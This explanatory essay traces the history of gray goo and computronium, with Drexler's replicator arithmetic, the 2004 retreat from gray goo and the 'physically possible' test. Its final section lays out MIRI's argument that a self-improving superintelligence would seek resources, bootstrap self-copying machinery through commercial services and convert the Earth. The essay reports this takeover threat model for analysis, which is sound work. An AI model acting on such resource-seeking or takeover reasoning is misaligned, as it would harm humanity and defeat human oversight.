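# Gray Goo, Computronium and the Test of Physical Possibility

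## What do "gray goo", "computronium" and "physically possible" mean?

Gray goo is a hypothetical catastrophe in which microscopic machines make copies of themselves out of living matter until little of the living world remains. Computronium is hypothetical matter arranged to perform as much computation as possible for its mass, volume or energy. Both ideas grew out of speculation about nanotechnology and computing in the 1980s and 1990s. They now appear in arguments about artificial intelligence as examples of what an AI that keeps improving itself might eventually do with the Earth. People who use them this way often defend them by arguing that no law of physics rules them out.

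### The two scenarios

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe gray goo as the work of self-copying nanorobots that can operate unaided in nature and turn "biomass" into "nanomass" across the whole globe. They prefer the term "global ecophagy", which uses Freitas's word for the consumption of an ecosystem by such machines. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who coined "gray goo", explained in a passage the Foresight Institute reproduces that the machines need be neither gray nor gooey. He wanted a name for something that could wipe out life and still be less interesting than a single species of weed.

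The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines computronium as the theoretically best possible computer per unit of matter. Other writers use the word more loosely to mean the best computer that existing materials would permit. Even the strict definition depends on how "best" is measured, since the design that performs the most operations per kilogram may not be the one that performs the most per joule.

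The main difference between the scenarios is purpose. Gray goo requires no intelligence in the machines. They and their copies keep copying themselves, and the growing population destroys the living world as a side effect. A person might release them deliberately, as a weapon, but the machines would still have no goal. In the computronium scenario, an intelligent system rebuilds matter to get more computation, for whatever reason, and the computronium itself need not copy anything.

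Hutter describes two ways such a system could expand. In an inward explosion, the system turns a fixed amount of matter into more and more efficient computers until the matter has become computronium. In an outward explosion, it turns more and more matter into computers of fixed efficiency until it runs out of matter it can reach and convert. Bystanders could in principle live beside an inward explosion, but an outward one would make them compete for resources with something more capable than they are, and Hutter expects them to lose. The outward explosion is closer to gray goo and could also involve it, because an AI might use self-copying machines for construction.

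### Replication and exponential growth

A replicator is any system, living or built, that makes working copies of itself from materials around it. A bacterium is one. If every copy goes on to make copies at the same rate, the population doubles at regular intervals, and the length of that interval is the doubling time. After n doublings a single replicator has become 2ⁿ replicators:

- 10 doublings give 1,024, or about a thousand;
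- 20 doublings give 1,048,576, or about a million;
- 30 doublings give about a billion.

Mass grows in the same way. If a single replicator weighs a trillionth of a gram, roughly as much as a bacterium, the total mass reaches about a gram after 40 doublings and a tonne after 60. Those last 20 doublings take 20 hours if the replicators double every hour, or 20 years if they double every year.

Exponential growth is also easy to misjudge while it is happening. A population that has used a thousandth of its raw material looks harmless, but it is only ten doublings from using all of it, and it uses half of the total in the last doubling.

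No population of replicators keeps doubling indefinitely. Replicators need usable forms of the right chemical elements, and energy to break old chemical bonds and form new ones. They also give off heat, which a dense mass of them must shed to avoid overheating. The waste-heat limit is the cap this puts on how fast they can replicate. Growth slows once any of these constraints starts to limit it, so the doubling rule describes only the early part of any real growth curve.

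### What the scenarios assume

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing that would build products to atomic precision by placing molecules at chosen positions. Ordinary chemistry relies mainly on random collisions to bring reacting molecules together. In molecular nanotechnology, a mechanical tool would hold a reactive molecule, carry it to a specific site on the workpiece and press it into place, so that a bond forms only there. The favored building material is diamondoid, a family of stiff materials with dense, strong carbon bonds. The classic gray goo scenario assumes this technology, but large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, as Drexler accepted in a 2004 paper (SpaceDaily, 2004).

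Recursive self-improvement means an AI improving the process that makes AI better, so that each gain helps produce the next. The idea goes back to a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quotes and reconstructs in *The Singularity*. Good called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it could far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good expected that first machine by 2000. He was more modest about the machines that would come after it, asking in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), "who am I to guess what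 principles they will devise?"

Chalmers explains why the process should repeat. If people build a machine more intelligent than any person, it will also be better than any person at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

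The argument establishes a direction, but much depends on the size of each step. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses economic models to show that Good's explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some part of the loop becomes a bottleneck. It reserves "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include loops that only multiply the speed of progress and loops whose gains soon fade. People who agree that recursive self-improvement is under way can therefore still disagree about where it leads.

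The "self" in "recursive self-improvement" can include more than one program editing its own code. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can equally run through AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and the computers they all depend on. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also treats the word as purely structural, and lists better training data and the division of labor among many AIs as routes to improvement alongside better code and designs. The process is recursive, under a definition that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, when a change increases the system's capacity to improve as well as its score on some task. In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI systems could soon be able to design, build and train more capable successors on their own, according to Axios'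 *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. On Chalmers's rough scale, a superintelligence is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He treats AI that merely exceeds the best human as a separate, earlier stage, and Good's argument is meant to show how that stage leads to superintelligence. The definition assumes that intelligence can be compared across very different systems, which Chalmers acknowledges and accepts for simplicity.

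He also distinguishes intelligence from speed, since a mind that thinks the same thoughts faster is not thereby more intelligent. The two could still compound. If each generation of machines needs two years of its own working time to build the next, and each runs twice as fast as the one before, then the generations take 2 calendar years, then 1, then ½, then ¼, and the whole infinite series is over in four years. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics prevent any real computer from completing that series. He claims only that speed and intelligence might be pushed as far as physics allows. Computronium is matter at that limit. Hutter adds that present computers are so far below it that converting the planet would produce a vastly different world even without any infinity.

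### Five claims that "possible" can make

"Possible" and "cannot" are each used to make several different kinds of claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives ten examples, including that nothing can travel faster than light, which would break a law of nature, and that nobody can get from London to New York in less than an hour, because no one has built a plane that fast. Both statements are true, but building a fast enough plane would make only the second one false.

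For a future technology, five claims are worth keeping apart:

1. It is *logically possible*: its description contains no contradiction.
2. It is *physically possible*: it is also consistent with the laws of nature.
3. It is *buildable with some technology*: some series of steps, with tools that somebody could come to have, leads to a working example.
4. It is *buildable by a given date*: somebody could complete those steps in time.
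5. It is *likely*: somebody probably will, given the costs, the obstacles and what people (or machines) want.

The first two are standard in philosophy. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the logically possible as whatever is consistent with the laws of logic, and the philosopher Salmón describes some kinds of possibility as broader than others, with natural possibility among the narrower ones. The other three belong to engineering and forecasting. The five are ordered from weakest to strongest, and each implies all the weaker ones. For example, if people will probably build a thing by 2100, then it is buildable by 2100. A weaker claim does not by itself imply a stronger one.

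A space elevator illustrates all five. It is a cable that runs from the equator to a counterweight beyond geostationary orbit, the altitude of 35,786 kilometers where a satellite keeps pace with the turning Earth. The Earth's rotation tends to fling the counterweight outward, which holds the cable taut, and robotic vehicles climb the cable with cargo. The National Space Society, an American advocacy group, describes this design.

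It is plainly logically possible. Whether it is physically possible turns on whether a cable of that length can carry its own weight, and here engineers have a trick: they can make the cable thickest at geostationary height, where the tension is greatest, and thin it toward the ground. The necessary ratio between the thickest and thinnest cross-sections is

taper ratio = e^(Φρ/σ),

where ρ is the density of the material, σ is its strength, and Φ, about 48 million joules per kilogram, is the net energy needed to raise a kilogram along the cable from the ground to geostationary height. The structural engineer Nicola Pugno (2007), in *Space elevator*, gives the results. Flawless carbon nanotubes need a ratio of only 1.9. Kevlar needs 260 million, and steel about 10³³. Yet every one of these is a finite number, so in principle any material would do. The writer Arthur C. Clarke took the point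 to its conclusion in the essay that appears as SpaceRef's *The Space Elevator*: one could use chewing gum, though the cable would probably outweigh the universe. A design can thus break no law of physics and still need more matter than exists.

It is an open question whether any technology would let anyone build a space elevator. Dennis Wright, president of the International Space Elevator Consortium, told Science Friday that three sufficiently strong materials already exist in the laboratory and that the challenge is to make them industrially. That will be difficult, since the longest single nanotube on public record measures about half a meter, according to the National Space Society. Pugno is more doubtful. He calculates that heat alone guarantees some missing atoms in a cable large enough for the elevator, and that these flaws hold its strength below about 45 gigapascals, against roughly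 100 for a perfect nanotube. At 45 gigapascals the taper ratio rises to about 4.6, which seems tolerable, but at 10 gigapascals, a strength measured in individual nanotubes, it rises to about 613. He answered the question of whether the elevator is out of order with "at present, yes; but never say never". An elevator on the Moon, where gravity is weaker, might need only existing materials.

The Japanese construction firm Obayashi announced in 2012 that it meant to complete a space elevator by 2050 and hoped to start around 2025. The start has slipped, but the company has kept its 2050 target. Someone could be confident that engineers will eventually master the materials and still think that target is unachievable.

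A space elevator could be physically possible and still unlikely to be built, because a builder would need money, permission and a reason to prefer a cable to rockets, as well as a cable that works. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 334 forecasters put the chance of one being built on Earth before 2100 at 9 percent, in response to a question by the user AdamKosloff (2018), *Will a space elevator successfully be built on Earth before 2100?*

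### The physical-possibility test

Drexler drew the same kind of distinction about gray goo in 2004. Runaway replicators were possible according to the laws of physics, he said in an Institute of Physics release that SpaceDaily published, but nobody could build them with the nanotechnology of the day. Many discussions of gray goo and computronium rely mainly on the first half of that statement. The physical-possibility test is the practice of judging a scenario credible because no known law of physics forbids it. As an argument it has three lines:

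1. No known law of physics forbids the scenario.
2. If no known law of physics forbids a scenario, then that scenario is credible.
3. Therefore the scenario is credible.

"Known" refers to the laws as physicists currently understand them. A "credible" scenario is one that deserves real weight in what we expect and prepare for, which is a higher bar than not being absurd. The first line is therefore a claim about physical possibility, the conclusion is a claim about likelihood or something close to it, and the second line connects them. Applied to gray goo, the first line means that no known law forbids machines that turn living matter into copies of themselves faster than anything can stop them. Applied to computronium, it means that no known law forbids an intelligent system from rebuilding a planet as a computer near the physical limit.

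## Where did the two ideas come from, and what became of gray goo?

Both ideas go back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s whether a machine could build another as complicated as itself. Factories normally make things simpler than themselves. A self-copying machine also needs a complete plan of itself, and if the plan is part of the machine, it seems that the plan must contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

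Von Neumann avoided the regress by using one written description in two ways. His machine has a constructor that reads a tape of instructions and builds whatever they describe, a copier that duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a controller that runs the other two in turn and puts the new tape into the new machine. If the tape describes all three parts, the result is a full duplicate that can repeat the process. The tape does not need to describe itself, because the copier reproduces it. The constructor is universal in the sense used in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, meaning that it can build any design the tape can specify, so the machine can also make other products.

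Cells turned out to use the same method, translating DNA into proteins and separately copying it. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler dates von Neumann's outline to 1951, two years before Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA, and notes that biologists have since found that cells follow von Neumann's principles.

Von Neumann's result concerns logic, so he could ignore most of the engineering. In his first version, the machine drew on a store of ready-made parts, and he did not have to explain where the parts or the energy came from. In a later version, he replaced the parts with an imaginary grid of squares, known as a cellular automaton. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its neighbors. The logic of self-copying led to gray goo, while the grid led to computronium by way of some unusual computer hardware.

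### Drexler's bottle

Drexler estimated how many atoms a version of von Neumann's scheme would need. His basic device is the assembler, a box with a robot arm about a hundred atoms long that presses molecules into place, following instructions on a tape. It would contain about a million atoms. A complete replicator would also need several more arms, a tape reader, equipment for processing chemicals and a simple computer of about 100 million atoms. The total is less than 150 million atoms, but he assumed a billion to leave a wide margin.

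He assumed that the replicator places a million atoms per second, which he thought modest for two reasons. The fastest enzymes already process nearly a million molecules per second, and small limbs move faster than large ones. An assembler arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm and could swing about fifty million times as often, so a million movements per second would be equivalent to about one movement a minute for a human arm. At that rate, placing a billion atoms takes 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium takes to divide in good conditions.

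He then imagined one such replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. If it alone did the copying, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. After a week the copies would fill the volume of a human cell, and after a century they would make a visible speck. But if every copy also made copies, ten hours would allow 36 doublings, giving 2³⁶, or 68,719,476,736, replicators. Drexler said the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day, outweigh the Earth in less than two, and exceed the mass of the Sun and all the planets four hours after that.

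The arithmetic is easy to check. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, which gives the following:

| Time | Doublings | Replicators | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | about 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | 66 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | about 1.5 tonnes |
| 38 hours | 138 | 3.5 × 10⁴¹ | more than the Earth |
| 44 hours | 157 | 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ | more than the Sun and planets |

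The 68 billion replicators would thus weigh about as much as a few grains of sand. The alarming figures all come from the later rows, and Drexler ended the passage by saying that the bottle would have run dry long before then. A bottle holding a kilogram of chemicals would be empty after about 55 doublings, or between 15 and 16 hours.

The bottle comes from a chapter called "Engines of Abundance", where Drexler uses it to explain how manufacturers could get assemblers by the ton, though people often quote it as a description of gray goo. A few pages later, a vat of assemblers grows a rocket engine in less than a day. The replicators in the bottle are also badly equipped to destroy anything, because somebody has to supply their fuel and raw materials in the right chemical form, much as von Neumann's machine relied on its store of parts. A similar machine in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*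 sits in a "special chemical bath" and absorbs what it needs from the liquid. A replicator that could live outside the bottle would have to find its own materials, break them down and power itself, and Drexler did not explicitly set aside any of the billion atoms in his estimate for that.

### What "gray" and "goo" meant

Drexler discussed that wilder machine seven chapters later. He imagined artificial "plants" that could crowd out real ones, even with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of 1986, and cover the land with inedible foliage. He also imagined tough, omnivorous "bacteria" that spread like pollen and reduced the living world to dust within days.

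Drexler supported these pictures by comparing assemblers with ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery. Evolution has confined life to what ribosomes can make. He argued that assemblers could make all of that and much else, so replicators based on them could do everything life can do, and more. He likened this to transistor computers beating vacuum-tube computers. The analogy is fairly loose. A wider choice of materials does not by itself make an organism better at finding food in a pond, and Drexler offered no design for the omnivorous machine and no calculation of how fast it could eat. Robert Freitas attempted the calculation in 2000, and the chemist Richard Smalley later denied that assemblers of this kind could work at all.

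Drexler presented "gray goo" as a phrase already current among people who followed nanotechnology. He explained that such replicators might be worthless even if they were "superior" in the evolutionary sense, meaning that they would win the competition with life. In the book, he compared them to crabgrass, a weed. The drab name suggests that success at spreading is no evidence of merit, and Drexler said the same about AI systems that might displace people.

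The chapter presents AI and replicators as the two basic threats from coming technology. Drexler expected each to speed up the other. Automated engineering would hasten the development of assemblers, and AI systems that could build better AI systems would bring an explosion of capability whose effects were hard to predict. The book that introduced gray goo to the public therefore already contained the combination that later writers on superintelligence would use.

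Drexler was less worried about accidents than his reputation suggests. He wrote that the threat meant "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents", but he also thought that engineers could prevent them without much trouble. They could:

- give replicators counters that stop them after a fixed number of copies;
- make them dependent on synthetic "vitamins" that do not occur in nature;
- store their instructions redundantly and repair any errors, so that mutations do not build up;
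- test dangerous designs inside sealed laboratories with a work space no wider than a human hair, surrounded by a charge that would incinerate the contents if anyone broke in.

He added that random changes usually make ordinary computer programs fail, so replicators run by such programs would evolve poorly even if a mutation got through. He called theft and abuse a "different and greater problem", because the safeguards would then face an intelligent opponent. States could use replicators as programmable germs. He expected a period of danger in any case, because a dangerous replicator would be much simpler to design than a defense against it, just as a bacterium is much simpler than an immune system.

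### How a worst case became a headline

The book gives gray goo only two paragraphs and a note. The idea first reached a mass audience through the science magazine Omni, which ran an article on nanotechnology in November 1986. Novelists then took up the idea. University of Toronto Magazine gives the example of Michael Crichton's *Prey* (2002), in which swarms of tiny flying robots evolve and attack people.

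The warning that technologists took most seriously came from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In his Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to a 1998 conversation in a hotel bar with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who told him that people would soon merge with robots. He had first set out his argument in October 1999, in a short talk that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000).

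Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots posed a danger that earlier weapons did not, because they could copy themselves. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and guarded information, and chemical and biological programs had usually needed large facilities. The new technologies would require only knowledge, so individuals and small groups could use them to cause what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought that gray goo could begin with a simple laboratory accident, and he concluded that people should give up some lines of research.

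Grouping the three technologies gave Joy's argument much of its force but hid a difference between them. In 2000, engineered organisms existed and did reproduce, while self-copying nanobots did not exist and nobody had a detailed design for one that could survive in the open. Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough therefore reasonably described genetic engineering, but it was a forecast about nanotechnology and robotics. Freitas wrote his calculation in direct response to the essay.

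In Britain the phrase became attached to the Prince of Wales, now King Charles III. Spiked's *Nanotechnology* (2003), a complaint that scientists were wasting time on mythical risks, lists some of the headlines. Scotland on Sunday reported on April 27, 2003 that the prince feared science could kill life on Earth, and two days later the Guardian explained "why Charles fears grey goo nightmare". He had reportedly asked to meet scientists from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, about the "enormous environmental and social risks" of nanotechnology. According to Times Higher Education's *IoP invites prince to meet 'grey-goo' experts* (2003), he was anxious that governments were funding the field heavily without regulating it properly.

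The prince may have got his concerns from *The Big Down*, a study by the campaigning organization ETC Group. ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* reports that he had ordered several copies, though he had not spoken to the group. Only four of the study's 80 pages discuss the kind of manufacturing that could lead to gray goo. Much of the rest covers the health effects of nanoparticles, the consequences for national economies and the risk of monopoly.

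The Prince of Wales gave his own account in *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology*, published in the Independent on Sunday on July 11, 2004. He wrote that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe that self-replicating robots would one day devour the planet, an idea he said belonged in science fiction. He was worried that only an estimated 5 percent of the European Union's nanotechnology research budget went to environmental, social and ethical questions, and he asked who would be liable if something went wrong. He also quoted John Carroll, a retired Cambridge engineering professor, who had compared the possible surprises to thalidomide, the drug that caused birth defects. Thalidomide illustrates his fears much better than gray goo does, because it was an ordinary product that people sold before they understood its effects.

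The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published their joint report on July 29, 2004. The science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had commissioned it in 2003, according to a member of the working group writing in Physics World, though people sometimes credit the prince with prompting it. The report described self-replicating machines as too far in the future to concern regulators. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) summarizes the report's urgent recommendations, which called for research into the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment and for rules to limit exposure to them.

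By this time "nanotechnology" had two meanings, which explains some of the confusion. Drexler had used it for machines that build things atom by atom, but most researchers now used it for a wide range of work on very small structures, such as the particles in sunscreen. The working group mainly assessed the second kind, because only that kind existed. It concluded that gray goo did not need regulating at that time, and left open whether physics would allow such machines.

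### What Drexler withdrew in 2004

Drexler had reopened the subject a few weeks earlier with "Safe Exponential Manufacturing," a paper he wrote for the journal Nanotechnology with Chris Phoenix, the research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. The Institute of Physics publicized the paper that June.

"Exponential" in the title means that a manufacturing system can help make more systems like itself, so that capacity doubles repeatedly. In 1986 Drexler mostly imagined swarms of small machines doing this in a liquid. The paper replaces the swarm with a factory. According to the institute's release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), simple robot arms fixed inside a larger factory would be more practical than vast numbers of complex free-floating robots. An arm taken out of the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. The factory would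 be about as mobile as a desktop printer and would need a supply of purified raw materials. Even the early machines leading to such a factory would be tools that could not work by themselves.

Phoenix and Drexler compared this arrangement to a blacksmith's tools, in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes. A blacksmith can use a set of tools to make a second set, but the tools do nothing when left alone. They called such systems "autoproductive" and argued that a manufacturer can safely have exponential growth by using only these systems and making sure that each lacks something it would need to copy itself unaided.

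A formula that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* takes from earlier work explains why so little is lost. Let C be the share of its own needs that a system can supply, which engineers call its closure. Then each unit of outside supplies supports

A = 1/(1 − C)

units of production. A system that makes 90 percent of what it needs gets ten units out of every one that people bring in, and one that makes 99 percent gets a hundred. Only at 100 percent does the formula stop giving a finite answer, because the system then needs nothing from anyone. A manufacturer can therefore capture most of the benefit of self-replication and still hold back a part without which the whole process stops.

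Freitas and Merkle, who wrote that book, objected to the word "autoproductive" because "auto" means "self", which suggests the opposite of what Drexler intended. They also pointed out that the idea was old. A NASA study had described remotely operated replicators in 1980, and engineers had known since the early 1990s about designs that receive all their instructions by broadcast. Drexler's own "vitamins" of 1986 were a similar idea. The 2004 paper's more important new claim was economic. The earlier safeguards made a free-living replicator safer, whereas Phoenix and Drexler argued that nobody who wants to manufacture things has a reason to build one.

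The paper's argument against accidental gray goo is roughly as follows. A factory can make whatever a swarm of replicators could make, more simply and efficiently. The factory cannot move about, gather its own materials or operate without direction, and engineers can develop it without ever building a machine that can. A replicator that does all of these things will therefore exist only if somebody sets out to create it, which would be difficult and bring no commercial return.

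This is a good argument against gray goo arising by accident, provided that the factory is the better product. No one has built either machine, so the comparison rests on design studies. The argument is weaker against malice, since a person who wants to destroy the living world does not care whether a factory could make goods more cheaply. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone could build a runaway replicator on purpose but regarded other weapons as the greater danger. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, quotes a newspaper summary of their view that the more serious worry is powerful, non-replicating weapons made with nanotechnology. The argument also counts against Joy's fear of individuals and small groups, because if the engineering is as hard as Phoenix and Drexler say, knowledge alone will not be enough to build a replicator for a long time.

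Drexler wrote that essay for Times Higher Education to explain how far he had retreated. He called gray goo an "obsolete distraction" and said that researchers had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier. If he could start again, he would choose a less catchy name (he suggested "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication") and talk much sooner about desktop factories, so that people would picture a bulky machine with a fan and rubber feet. He did not regret raising the risk, because he thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without it. He repeated that runaway replication "is not forbidden by physical law".

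Drexler changed his position on one of the five claims that people can make with the word "possible": he lowered his estimate of likelihood but kept his view on physical possibility. Newspapers had trouble reporting this. Drexler complained that the Sydney Morning Herald had him saying that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and then, two sentences later, warning of a far more serious danger. He also thought that the scare had led some scientists to deny, wrongly, that molecular manufacturing was possible at all, because they wanted to keep their own work from being associated with gray goo.

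The change of emphasis has lasted. The grant-making organization Open Philanthropy (2015), in notes on a conversation with Drexler, records the importance of distinguishing the manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* from that in *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book. *Nanosystems* already described factories with machines in fixed positions. Anyone who cites Drexler for gray goo is citing the first book and should add that he came to prefer the design in the second.

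### How computronium changed its meaning

Computronium never became a public scare, and its history is mostly about how the word's meaning changed. It began with Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who built computers specifically to run cellular automata.

They did so because a cellular automaton resembles physics. In physics, each small region directly affects only the regions next to it, and the same rules apply everywhere. A grid whose cells follow simple local rules can therefore imitate a flowing gas or a growing crystal naturally. A conventional computer handles such a grid awkwardly, because one processor has to visit the cells in turn and fetch the contents of each from a distant memory. Toffoli and Margolus wanted hardware with the same layout as the problem, so that many cells could change at once.

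The 1991 paper "Programmable Matter" proposed a computing medium made of small, identical elements spread evenly through three dimensions. Each element would exchange signals only with its neighbors. Users could join pieces into a lump of any size, and a larger lump would simulate a larger region or the same region in more detail. They could also reprogram the lump with different rules, so the same block could simulate a fluid and later a magnet. The word "matter" in the title is close to literal, since users would buy the material by volume and set its properties in software.

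Ivan Amato reported on the work in Science on August 23, 1991, under the headline "Speculating in Precious Computronium". The word sounds like a chemical element, which suited a material meant only to compute. At this stage, computronium was a proposed kind of hardware. It did not have to be the best computer that physics allows, or be made out of a planet.

The larger ambition came from people who thought minds could live inside computers. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that machines could one day run human minds as programs, and that intelligence would spread outward from Earth. In his essay "Pigs in Cyberspace" (1992), this expansion eventually turns the inhabited part of the universe into cyberspace, where every physical event does useful computing. If minds are programs, ordinary rock is wasted, because its atoms could be used to run them. Moravec also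 saw that existing people might lose out, and Joy quotes a passage from his book *Robot* in which robotic industries compete for matter, energy and space until biological humans can no longer afford to live.

Moravec's ideas were popular among the Extropians, a movement of the late 1980s and 1990s that hoped to overcome aging, scarcity and the other limits of human life through technology. Its email list brought together people interested in nanotechnology, AI and the far future, who adopted the existing word "computronium" for matter put to the best possible computational use. Yudkowsky (2001) jokes about their attitude in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defining computronium as matter transformed from its natural state and then remarking that a true Extropian would say computronium is matter's natural state.

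Robert Bradbury, who took part in those discussions, worked out what such a computer might look like on the scale of a solar system. The physicist Freeman Dyson had suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilization might surround its star with collectors to capture all its light. In the late 1990s Bradbury proposed several layers of collectors, one inside another, and called the result a Matrioshka brain after the Russian nesting dolls. The innermost layer absorbs sunlight, uses the energy to compute and gives it off as heat. The next layer out is cooler, so it can run on that heat, and it passes the energy on at a lower temperature. This continues until the heat is too cool to be worth using.

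The energy does not disappear along the way. A Matrioshka brain in steady operation must finally radiate as much power as its star produces, which for the Sun is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a cool surface radiates much less per square meter than a hot one. The radius of the outermost layer is

R = √(L / 4πσT⁴),

where L is the star's power output, T is the temperature of the layer and σ is the constant that relates temperature to radiated heat. Around the Sun, an outer layer at room temperature would need a radius of about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Because R depends on T squared, a layer ten times colder would have to be a hundred times larger, several times as wide as the orbit of Neptune. To find enough material, Bradbury expected self-replicating machines to take apart asteroids and planets. The computer that the Extropians imagined would thus depend on the kind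 of technology that made gray goo seem possible, working this time under direction.

Yudkowsky established the new meaning in the glossary of that 2001 document, an early plan for building safe and benevolent AI. His definition requires an "optimized, maximally efficient computer", and he adds that what qualifies depends on the level of technology assumed. Drexler's mechanical nanocomputer, which would calculate by sliding molecular rods, is probably too primitive, because each working part uses hundreds or thousands of atoms. A three-dimensional cellular automaton in which every atom has a computational role would be a better example.

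That example still resembles Toffoli and Margolus's design, but the elements have shrunk to atoms, and the material must now be impossible to improve on rather than just useful for simulating physics. Yudkowsky then jokingly extends the term to versions built from neutron-star matter and hypothetical particles, and to a pocket-sized one of his own invention that combines negative mass with wormholes. The joke depends on the loose definition, because a material specified only as "the best possible" gets better whenever someone imagines new physics.

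Drexler praised the document for starting to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future. The document also mentions an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to solve the Riemann hypothesis. So by 2001 the same few writers were discussing converted matter both as a hope and as a way for an AI to destroy everyone.

Kurzweil brought the hopeful version to a much wider public. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that intelligence would spread from human brains into machines, then through the matter and energy of the solar system, and finally across the universe, reorganizing everything it reached to compute as well as the laws of physics permit. Since then, "computronium" has usually meant the best computer that anyone could make from a given supply of matter or energy. The standard examples are a planet and the whole output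 of a star. Under this definition, even an Earth-sized lump of the 1991 hardware would not be computronium if the same atoms could be arranged to compute better.

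## How do arguments about self-improving AI end in converted matter?

Kurzweil and the Extropians hoped that intelligence would rebuild the solar system on people's behalf. The argument that self-improving AI is dangerous uses much the same picture, except that the AI does the rebuilding for purposes of its own. Yudkowsky has put forward several versions since 2001, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, still defends the main claims. At full length the argument has six steps:

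1. AI speeds up AI research, so that each improvement helps to produce the next.
2. This process leads to a superintelligence.
3. Almost any goal the superintelligence might have is easier to achieve with more matter and energy.
4. To get control of matter quickly, the superintelligence designs small machinery that copies itself fast.
5. It uses existing commercial services to make the first machines, and those machines build better ones.
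6. It then no longer needs people, and it uses the Earth's matter for its own ends.

The steps in these arguments need different kinds of evidence. Some are forecasts about technology, one is a claim about motives, and those about machinery depend on chemistry and engineering.

### What supports the steps

The basic reason to expect a loop is Good's 1965 argument that designing AI is itself intellectual work. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) adds reasons why progress should not stop at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many processors, while the width of the birth canal has limited the size of the human brain. MIRI also cites AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to outplaying every human in three days. Go has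 fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could generate all its own practice. Its success is good evidence that human ability is no natural stopping point, but weaker evidence about how fast an AI would improve at work without such a clear measure of success.

The claim that a self-improving AI would seek matter and energy connects its intelligence to physical catastrophe. *Creating Friendly AI* calls this pursuit a "convergent subgoal", meaning that it is useful for many different final goals. Yudkowsky gives the example of turning all the matter in the solar system into computronium or into machinery for acting on the world, which would serve any goal that more computing or physical power could advance even slightly.

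A simple inequality shows why a slight advance could be enough. Let δ be the gain that the system expects from converting the planet, and let c be the value that it places on what the conversion would destroy. The system prefers conversion if

δ > c.

The value of c is enormous for almost any person, but it is zero for a system whose goal makes no reference to people, oceans or the present arrangement of the planets. Any positive δ is then enough for the system to favor conversion.

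Yudkowsky noted exceptions. A system whose goal is to get something done once, in a way that nothing can later undo, has no reason to keep gathering resources afterward, and a system whose goal is to shut itself down will not try to survive. He also stressed that a system will not adopt a subgoal that its own goal rules out, however common that subgoal is among goals in general. The claim therefore covers superintelligences that place little or no value on what is already here. MIRI thinks developers are very likely to build one by accident, because they do not know how to give an AI the goals they intend.

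The main support for the claim about machinery comes from biology. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, points out that algae are already solar-powered, self-copying factories about a micron wide that can double in less than a day. Their ribosomes will assemble whatever protein the instructions specify. The supplement argues that an intelligent designer could do much better than evolution, which proceeds by small changes that must each be useful on their own. The size of the improvement depends on chemistry, and the time it would take depends partly on how many experiments the designer would need.

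An AI without its own factory could start by ordering biological molecules from firms that already make them on request. The supplement suggests using such molecules to build more precise tools, which could then build stronger and smaller ones. This makes the start look easy, but the later stages could still be difficult because each generation of tools has to work well enough to make the next.

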